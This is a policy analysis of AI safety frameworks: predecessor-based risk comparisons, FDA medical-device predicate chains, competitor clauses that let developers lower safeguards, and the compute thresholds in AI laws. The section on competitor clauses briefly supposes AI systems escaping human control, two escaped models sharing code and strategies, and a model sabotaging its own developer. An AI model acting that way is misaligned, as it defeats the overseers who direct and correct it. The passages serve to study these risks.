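| Release after the original | Highest risk if each release may exceed its predecessor by 10% | Highest risk if each release may exceed the original by 10% |
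|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10*R* | 1.10*R* |
| 5th | 1.61*R* | 1.10*R* |
| 10th | 2.59*R* | 1.10*R* |
| 20th | 6.73*R* | 1.10*R* |

If the original model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe each year, the tenth release could carry about 2.6 in a thousand and the twentieth about 6.7, even if every release followed the rule. A company with four releases a year would reach the tenth in two and a half years.

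These figures are the most the rule allows, and actual risk could rise more slowly or fall. Better safeguards might make a more capable model less dangerous than its predecessor.

Small increases are also very hard to measure. Suppose 6.6 per cent of novices complete a dangerous task with the reference model, which was the success rate of the internet group in the 2025 biology trial. A 10 per cent increase in risk would raise that to about 7.3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 23,000 people in each group. The 2025 trial had 153 people in total. After ten such increases, the success rate would be about 17 per cent, and roughly 145 people per group would be enough to distinguish it from 6.6 per cent.

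A fixed reference model helps with measuring small changes as well as with their accumulation. If a company compares each model only with its predecessor, it may honestly report no significant difference ten times in a row, even though comparing the tenth model with the original would probably reveal one. The company also needs harder tests once two models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, because their scores will be about equal however much they differ in ability.

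With a fixed reference, the second 10 per cent increase raises a model's risk to 1.21*R*, which is over the limit. The developer must then reduce the risk with safeguards or carry out a full assessment and decide whether 1.21*R* is acceptable. If it is, the newly assessed model can become the next reference. Risk can still rise, but someone has to approve the higher total. This protection is lost if the full assessment also amounts to a comparison with the previous model, because the developer would then be approving another 10 per cent increase without judging whether the total is acceptable.

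Like a fixed baseline year, a fixed reference model becomes less useful as newer models advance far beyond it. Under the EU Code, a model that introduces a materially different route to harm can't count as similarly safe, so its developer has to go back to a full assessment.

### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

American regulators have judged new medical devices by earlier ones for about fifty years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles most of the devices it reviews through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) explains that manufacturers frequently do this with bench tests and descriptions, without a trial on patients.

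High-risk devices such as implantable pacemakers are supposed to go through premarket approval, where the manufacturer has to use a clinical trial to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes another route, De Novo classification, for low-to-moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Once the FDA has authorised a De Novo device, manufacturers can cite it as a predicate for later devices, much as a fully assessed AI model can become a reference for its successors.

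In 510(k) clearance, a device cleared by comparison with an earlier one can itself serve as the predicate for a later device. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, calls this "daisy-chaining" and warns that it can quickly become difficult to work out how a manufacturer established a device's equivalence. Patients then have little way to find out what evidence supports a device.

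Surgical meshes show how little evidence there can be at the start of a chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced their predicates and found 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two of these, Mersilene (183 descendants) and Prolene, were on sale before Congress introduced the present system of device review in 1976, and the FDA's website has no information about their safety or effectiveness. Six others lack the summaries that the law requires. The summaries for the remaining three mention bench tests without giving details or results, and include no clinical data.

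The pre-1976 meshes resemble the AI models on the market before July 2025 because, in each case, legislators or drafters needed a starting point and chose products already in use. Decades later, the public record still contains no clinical evidence for some of the meshes most often used as starting points. This doesn't prove that those meshes are unsafe, and the FDA may hold unpublished data. But a surgeon who traces the comparisons back to learn why a new mesh is acceptable may reach a product with no published clinical evidence.

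The 510(k) route has also admitted devices it was not meant for. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of research on American and European device rules, cites a US government audit of the years 2003 to 2007, when the FDA considered 342 submissions for high-risk devices through this route and cleared 228. The auditors concluded that the FDA should either put those devices in a lower risk class or require premarket approval.

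### What the recall studies found

Researchers often judge the 510(k) route by recalls, in which a manufacturer withdraws or corrects a device. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because they depend on people reporting problems, and faults are more likely to be found in devices that doctors use often. But recalls provide a long public record of products that looked acceptable at first and later proved faulty.

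Early studies made the route look dangerous. The same review describes an analysis by Zuckerman and colleagues, which found that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71 per cent) concerned devices with 510(k) clearance. That percentage is weak evidence of the risk of any one device, though, without the number of devices on the market.

Dubin and colleagues calculated the share of devices that were recalled, which the earlier analysis had not done. They followed 28,246 devices with 510(k) clearance and 310 with premarket approval, all cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017, through the end of 2019. Manufacturers recalled 10.7 per cent of the 510(k) devices and 27.1 per cent of those with premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.8 and 5.2 per cent. After adjusting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to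 be recalled at any given point, and 7.3 times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind. The 510(k) devices made up about 99 per cent of the total, so their 71 per cent share of serious recalls in the earlier analysis no longer looks alarming.

This result does not show that comparing a device with a predicate is a better test than a clinical trial. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, and the FDA requires follow-up studies of these devices more often, and those studies reveal more faults. To separate the effect of the route from the effect of the device's risk, researchers would need to compare similar devices that reached the market by different routes.

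Other researchers have asked whether a fault in a predicate predicts a fault in its successor, which is closer to the problem of AI reference models. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by a team that included Kushal Kadakia and Harlan Krumholz, examined 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. American regulations allow a recalled device to serve as a predicate, and of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44.1 per cent) had used one with a recall of the same severity.

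Manufacturers had used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant that also had a serious recall. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* reports that devices with a seriously recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as the descendants of matched predicates. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 3.6 to 11.4, but even its lower end is well above equal risk.

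The study can't establish why. A new device may have inherited a flaw in its predicate's design, or both may belong to a type of product that is hard to make safely, a factor that matching only partly corrects for. Banning the use of recalled devices as predicates would help much less in the second case. In either case, the predicate's record was a strong warning about the new device, but the rules still let manufacturers rely on the comparison.

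The EU's AI Code is stricter here. If a reference model loses its safe status, the developer of a model that relied on it has up to six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. The weakness is that the developer can take that long to respond, and that it mostly decides for itself whether there are reasonable grounds to doubt the reference.

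Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied a larger group of devices with 510(k) clearance. According to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, manufacturers recalled 4,007 of the 35,176 devices, or 11.4 per cent, which is close to the 10.7 per cent that Dubin and colleagues found. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports that devices that cited several predicates were more likely to be recalled. A manufacturer can show that one feature resembles one older device and another resembles a second, even though no earlier product has combined the two. The same could happen with an AI model that takes its knowledge of chemistry from one predecessor and its ability to operate software from another.

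### The case for the 510(k) route

Most devices that come through the route are never recalled. In the sample that Dubin and colleagues studied, about 89 per cent had no recall over two to twelve years, and more than 99 per cent avoided the most serious kind. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found lower recall rates in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*. Of 3,194 plastic-surgery devices that the FDA cleared from 2008 to 2023, manufacturers recalled 197 (6.2 per cent), and only 11 had a recall of the most serious kind. The FDA argued similarly in response to the 2023 studies, comparing fewer than 150 recalls in five years with more than 120,000 devices. That count presumably covers only the most serious recalls, since the total is far higher.

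The route also brings new versions of devices to patients sooner. One of Everhart's co-authors, Pinar Karaca-Mandic, told the University of Minnesota that it "energizes innovation and competition". She favoured keeping it and adding guidance for device characteristics linked to more recalls. But Dubin and colleagues note that the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the route in 2011 and recommended phasing it out.

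The defence is persuasive for products that change a little at a time and whose failures a manufacturer can notice and correct. If one device in nine is eventually recalled, and most of those recalls are not of the most serious kind, the benefit of quick access may well outweigh the harm. AI safety thresholds concern much rarer and larger harms. An average over thousands of devices is reassuring because each failure affects a limited number of patients, whereas a single failure at one of these thresholds could be catastrophic. Recalls also work less well for some AI models, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot retrieve downloaded copies.

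### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA now uses the same route for medical devices that contain AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) covers all 168 that the agency authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 came through 510(k) clearance and nine through the De Novo route. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) clearance and 372 for De Novo. The novelty of De Novo devices may explain part of that gap, but the shorter 510(k) review still gives manufacturers a good reason to look for a predicate.

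The researchers could identify a main predicate for 155 of the devices. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and the oldest dated from 2006. The devices relied on 141 different main predicates, 137 of which had also come through 510(k) clearance. Most chains of predicates therefore go back at least two comparisons before reaching a device that the FDA examined another way.

According to the FDA's list, 50 of the 141 predicates contained no AI. A manufacturer might compare software that learned from thousands of scans with a conventional program for the same purpose, but the two can fail differently. A conventional program follows rules that engineers wrote, while software that learned from patients at one hospital may do badly with patients elsewhere. Such a comparison would be difficult under the EU's test for AI models, because the developer would have to show that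 no known difference in design could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

There is often too little public information about these devices to check the claimed equivalence. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of ill patients a device correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Only 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the patients the device was tested on. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the 510(k) route lets such gaps carry over from one device to the next. A manufacturer doesn't have to test whether a new device improves patients' health if nobody tested whether its predicate did.

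Recall figures for AI devices are still preliminary. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 per cent. This is less than half the rate in the broader studies, but many of the AI devices were new, with little time to fail. The median recall came 1.2 years after authorisation, so problems tended to appear early. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study of their performance with patients.

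In 2026, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. Few devices had been formally withdrawn. The association doesn't prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls, since manufacturers who run such studies may also be more careful in other ways. But it suggests that regulators can learn something from direct evidence about a new product that they can't learn from its resemblance to an older one.

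The FDA has begun to offer manufacturers of AI devices another way to handle frequent updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make to its software, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the plan sets limits relative to the version under review, later updates cannot gradually move beyond them, because the manufacturer compares every update with that version. Almarie and colleagues found such plans in 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024.

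## Lowering safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones

Under several safety frameworks, a company can weaken the safeguards on a model that has crossed a threshold if a competitor offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. In an October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks, at least six of which measured risk, explicitly or implicitly, against competitors' models.

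The brief calls it unusual to lower safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. An aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The French transport principle of "overall at least as good" compares a new system with the state of the art, while a competitor clause compares a model with one that has weaker protection than the developer's own rules require.

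### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The policy made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic would take an extra risk to prevent a worse one. Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

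The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a much broader clause, which Anthropic kept in May 2025. It said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Lowering the safeguards no longer had to help stop the other developer. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own models would be small in that situation. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

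The third version, which took effect in February 2026, built conditions about rivals' behavior into the policy's basic structure. As of version 3.4, Anthropic separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but in an appendix it commits to staying in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

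For some thresholds, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for the industry. For example, it expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation for weapons that people with basic technical backgrounds could make. The two differ more for novel weapons. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses of its models, but it recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed. That would probably mean security at about the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND.

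When Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are, the 2026 policy gives it a reason not to bind itself to the stricter recommendations. Under the 2024 clause, the same uncertainty was a reason to keep its safeguards at full strength, because the exception applied only if a rival fell short.

Supporters and critics disagree about how large a change this was. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast". A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic could have stated such a condition directly, and called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

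The older texts give each side some support. They made Anthropic's commitment conditional on what competitors did, but only as an exception for an unusual situation. The May 2025 version opens by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. That opening does not mention that the commitment depended on anyone else.

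### OpenAI's clause and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under the heading "Marginal risk". The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards for that type of capability if it meets three conditions:

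- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Another passage lets rivals' behaviour influence decisions without these conditions. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient. One factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and the public evidence about their safeguards. The group could therefore recommend accepting weaker safeguards partly because competitors had released dangerous models, and OpenAI would not have to announce that this had affected the decision. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which the board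 can reverse.

By the start of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework that the Free Press Journal reported on in August. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 definition of Critical at the end of October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes layers of protection, from isolated test environments during research to defences against misuse after release. It is not known whether the rewritten framework will keep the competitor clause.

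Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, may limit what the company can do under the clause. OpenAI wrote it in 2026 to meet legal requirements, including those of California and the EU. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. The passages on accepting risk and choosing safeguards contain no exception for when competitors have weaker safeguards. However, OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and a company that judges acceptable risk by what its competitors do could reach much the same result without a special clause.

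### How four other developers use the comparison

Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September 2025. It can still adjust its security levels for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon include the comparison in their thresholds by asking what a model adds to what is already available. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a disaster would not happen without "this particular model". If this is read literally, two equally dangerous models could both fall short of the threshold, since an attacker deprived of one could use the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

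A company's model never crosses this kind of threshold if enough similar models are already available, so the company doesn't have to relax any safeguards or explain an exception.

### Why a developer might follow a less careful rival

The developers' main argument is that safeguards do little good if attackers can go elsewhere. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and one company's model refuses while another's helps freely. The first company's filters cost money and occasionally block legitimate scientists, but they don't keep the terrorist from getting help from the other model. Google DeepMind makes this argument when it writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

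Anthropic adds that restraint by one company could make matters worse. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This reasoning supports continuing development more than it supports removing protections from a product. A company that stops training for a year may fall far behind, but one that keeps its filters against weapons work loses some customers and money and can still build its next model.

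Competition can also favour stronger protection. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, prepare a company for later regulation, and limit the damage to its name after an incident. None of the frameworks they examined openly gives commercial disadvantage as a reason for its clause, but Williams and colleagues consider it a likely motive.

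The argument that attackers can go elsewhere is sound only if total risk across the market stays about the same when one more company lowers its safeguards.

### The three things a developer would have to verify

According to Williams and colleagues, a company making that claim has to show that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

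The first step is difficult because developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a competitor's model, because published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or not comparable with its own. It helps when developers evaluate each other's models, as they have sometimes done.

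Better common measures would also help. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

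For the second step, the company needs to know about safeguards that its rival may keep secret for commercial or security reasons. Testing the model from outside reveals only some of them. A rival that lacks a familiar filter may also use a different method that works equally well. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has described making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company in that position would find it hard to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

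For the third step, a company must define a "meaningful" increase (OpenAI's word) or a "small" one (Anthropic's in 2025), and estimate which safeguards it could weaken and by how much. The frameworks do not explain how to do either.

In the first two steps, a company may overestimate the rival's capabilities or underestimate the rival's protections. Either mistake can lead it to lower its own safeguards wrongly, and commercial pressure encourages both. If the company is 80 per cent confident at each of the three steps, and its possible errors are independent, it should be only about 51 per cent confident that all three conclusions are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

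### When total risk would stay the same

Even with perfect information about a rival, a company can increase total risk by matching it. For misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold for the total to stay the same:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know about the rival's less protected model. They may not, since developers often keep evidence of dangerous capabilities private, and an attacker may choose a famous product over a more useful one.
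- **Low switching costs.** Attackers can move to that model easily. This is probably true in most cases, but a downloadable model may need expensive hardware and technical skill that a chatbot on a website doesn't.
- **No complementarities.** Attackers gain nothing by using both models together. The brief considers this condition unlikely to hold, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

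An invented example shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success without an unprotected model and 2 per cent with one. A rival's unprotected model is already available, but only 700 of the people know about it and can use it. The other 300 use a well-known product whose safeguards work. On average there will be 17 successful attacks, 14 by the first group and 3 by the second. If the company behind the well-known product removes its safeguards, all 1,000 have a 2 per cent chance and the expected number rises to 20. If using both models together raised everyone's chance to 2.5 per cent, it would rise to 25.

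The developers' argument assumes that all 1,000 people were already using the rival's model and that the two models did not complement each other. In that case, the expected number would have stayed at 20.

Accidents are different because people do not seek them out. If a model gives bad medical advice or worsens users' mental health, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second company that drops its safeguards exposes its own users to that harm, even if a rival's product is already just as unsafe.

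The argument is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, and note that two such models could double the probability. If the risks are independent, the second model raises the chance of at least one event from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent (1 − 0.99²). The second developer therefore adds almost as much risk as the first, even though it could truthfully say that a rival was already running the same risk. With ten such models, the total would reach about 9.6 per cent.

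Treating the two models' escapes as independent is a simplification. If both models had the same flaw and failed in exactly the same circumstances, the total chance of an escape could stay near 1 per cent. It can't exceed 2 per cent, but one model's escape could make the other's more likely. The two might then exchange code and strategies and become harder to control.

Competitor clauses do not distinguish between filters on what users can ask and monitoring of the model's own behavior. A company could reasonably argue for relaxing its filters on chemistry questions when a better chemistry model is freely available, but that argument would not justify relaxing its monitoring of a model that might sabotage the company itself.

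### Sudden and gradual erosion

The GovAI brief describes two ways competitor clauses could weaken safety across the industry. In a "race to the bottom", one developer abandons its safeguards and others quickly follow to avoid a disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. In gradual erosion, each company makes a small reduction that looks harmless by itself, and nobody notices how large the combined reduction has become. Risk accumulates in the same way when a developer judges each new model only by its predecessor, except that here the small increases come from several companies.

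OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival helps protect against a race to lower safeguards. If two companies with equally strong safeguards both make that promise, neither can lower its safeguards first, because they would then be weaker than the other's. A race can start only if a third company without such a promise lowers its safeguards.

The promise sets no minimum for how much more protective OpenAI must remain. If its filters stopped 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 51 per cent and still be more protective. If the rival then fell to 20 per cent, OpenAI could lower its safeguards again. Only the other main condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would prevent this. OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met, and it could find each step too small to matter.

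Gradual erosion is easier to detect if someone tracks total risk. Williams and colleagues think it is especially plausible without a regulator or other body that does so. Anthropic's risk reports could help because, as thezvi notes, they cover absolute risk even when marginal risk is small, but one company's reports do not cover the whole industry.

Common standards would address the competitive problem more directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed capability limits. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason, since shared rules would let developers be cautious without falling behind. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the rules.

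Courts might also discourage companies from using these clauses. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy with a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. An AI company would be in a particularly weak position if it had recognised a danger and installed safeguards, then removed them because a competitor had none. It could no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The brief does not offer a full legal analysis, so this remains a possibility.

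### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters developers publish for download, are the hardest case. Users can run them on their own computers, without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain them to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The case for a competitor clause is stronger when the competitor's model can be downloaded, for two reasons. A rival can test the model directly, which removes much of the guesswork from the first two steps of verification. Nobody can retrieve the downloaded copies either, so a closed company that keeps strict safeguards can't hope that the less protected alternative will disappear.

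The EU's Code of Practice applies a version of this argument to security. Companies that sign it must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but the sixth commitment exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose parameters are publicly downloadable. There is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Williams and colleagues read this as permission to compare security risks with those of open models. They find it less clear whether the EU rules allow the same comparison for safety risks, which the fifth commitment covers.

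There is a good reason to treat security against model theft differently from safeguards on a public chatbot. Anyone who can steal a model's parameters and run them can probably run a downloadable model too, so switching to one would be easy. Safeguards on a public chatbot also stop people without those skills, for whom a downloadable model may be a poor substitute.

Even for theft, the argument works only if the open model is at least as good at the dangerous task. A closed model that is weaker overall may still contain more knowledge about viruses or software flaws. The exemption also expands as open models improve. If the best open model scores 80 on a reliable scale of dangerous capability, closed models below 80 need no protection on this reasoning. If someone then releases an open model that scores 90, the exemption extends to closed models between 80 and 90. One developer's decision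 can thus lower the standard for many others, and withdrawing the model later cannot raise it again.

The same reasoning is more dangerous when a developer uses it to justify another open release. The developer may argue that its model adds little risk because it only copies a capability that people already have. That may be true, but the developer cannot recall the model if it turns out to add more risk, perhaps because it is easier to use than the old one or complements it. A company that weakens the filters on a model it runs itself can restore them the next day and limit further harm. A developer therefore needs much stronger evidence for the comparison with an existing open model when its new model will also be open.

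### Use of the clauses so far

These policies and announcements include no case of a developer publicly invoking a competitor clause. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's pause in September came closer to that situation, but OpenAI was adding precautions despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing how careful its rivals were. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, Help Net Security reported that the model kept the protections OpenAI had built for Astra.

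Outsiders might not know if a rival's model had influenced a decision. OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement only when it uses the formal clause, but its Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors' models in ordinary decisions. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could conclude, without having to change any safeguard, that a model falls below their thresholds because similar help is already available.

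## Where the compute and casualty figures in AI laws come from

Companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them, whereas a developer can decide case by case how its model compares with a rival's. The EU, the US federal government, California and New York have all used an amount of computation to determine this. The two states also use numbers of casualties and dollars to define the catastrophes that companies must guard against. Officials have explained fairly well why they wanted numerical limits but have said much less about why they chose these numbers.

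### How to count computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a basic calculation with two numbers, such as addition or multiplication, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

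*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate the total compute used to train a model. One calculates it from the hardware and the training time. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the training run reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290.

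The other method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a short piece of text. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, so the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion), a little under two-thirds of the EU's figure.

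According to *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, the EU's compute total includes the main training run, along with any fine-tuning and production of synthetic training data meant to improve the model before deployment. It does not include the computation a model uses to answer questions after release.

### Why the EU chose 10²⁵

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the Act's compute threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models", and that training a model of that size cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. The recital describes it as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

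Journalists asked the Commission about the compute threshold shortly after negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission said the threshold was meant to cover the current generation of frontier models, and that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would apply to particular models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini.

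*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of rules that focus on models, collects estimates of training compute for several models from that period. The last two columns show each estimate divided by the EU and US figures.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Multiple of 10²⁵ | Multiple of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.39 | 0.04 |
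| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.63 | 0.06 |

The negotiators had a threshold of 10²⁵ in their draft by early December 2023. GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models were then above it, and Claude 2 was below it. This fits the purpose the Commission gave but doesn't explain the exact number, though a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would have left GPT-4 out and one of 3 × 10²⁴ would have brought Claude 2 in. Erben and colleagues, who worked with the EU's AI Office, write only that the threshold was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

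The EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations is based on precedent. It reflects how much computation was used to train the leading models of 2023. In its explanation, the Commission does not connect the figure to any particular harm or to an ability that appears at that level.

### High-impact capabilities

The compute figure stands in for the Act's test of whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that has them counts as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

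The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Because the definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, the standard rises as they improve. Suppose the best model scores 50 on a reliable scale of ability in 2023 and 90 in 2026. A model that scores 50 meets the definition in 2023 but not in 2026, although its abilities haven't changed. The definition would also cover the best models even if none of them were dangerous.

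The drafters would probably have given a date if they had meant to fix the definition at the Act's adoption. The Commission also seems to read the definition as changing over time, since it expects the group of models with systemic risk to change with the state of the art and as society adapts.

The compute figure stays the same until the Commission changes it, so the two tests increasingly give different results. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 falls under the presumption even if its model is years behind the most advanced ones, in which case it would have good grounds to contest the presumption. The number of such companies keeps growing. Erben and colleagues report that the computation used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At 4.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months.

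### How many models are above each line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives estimates for April 2025 and a forecast based on past growth.

| Line | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The counts come from the research institute Epoch AI and rest partly on indirect evidence, because most companies do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies known to own enough hardware. To find models from lesser-known developers, it looked for test scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to exceed 10²⁵ operations.

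In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) estimated that training runs at the two thresholds cost very roughly $10 million and $100 million. Few companies had spent the larger sum on one run, but many had spent the smaller one, probably including Mistral in France. Clark predicted that the EU, which uses the lower threshold, would have to regulate far more companies than it anticipated.

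France and Germany soon wanted a higher threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that they hoped to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ because the current figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for regulators to examine properly.

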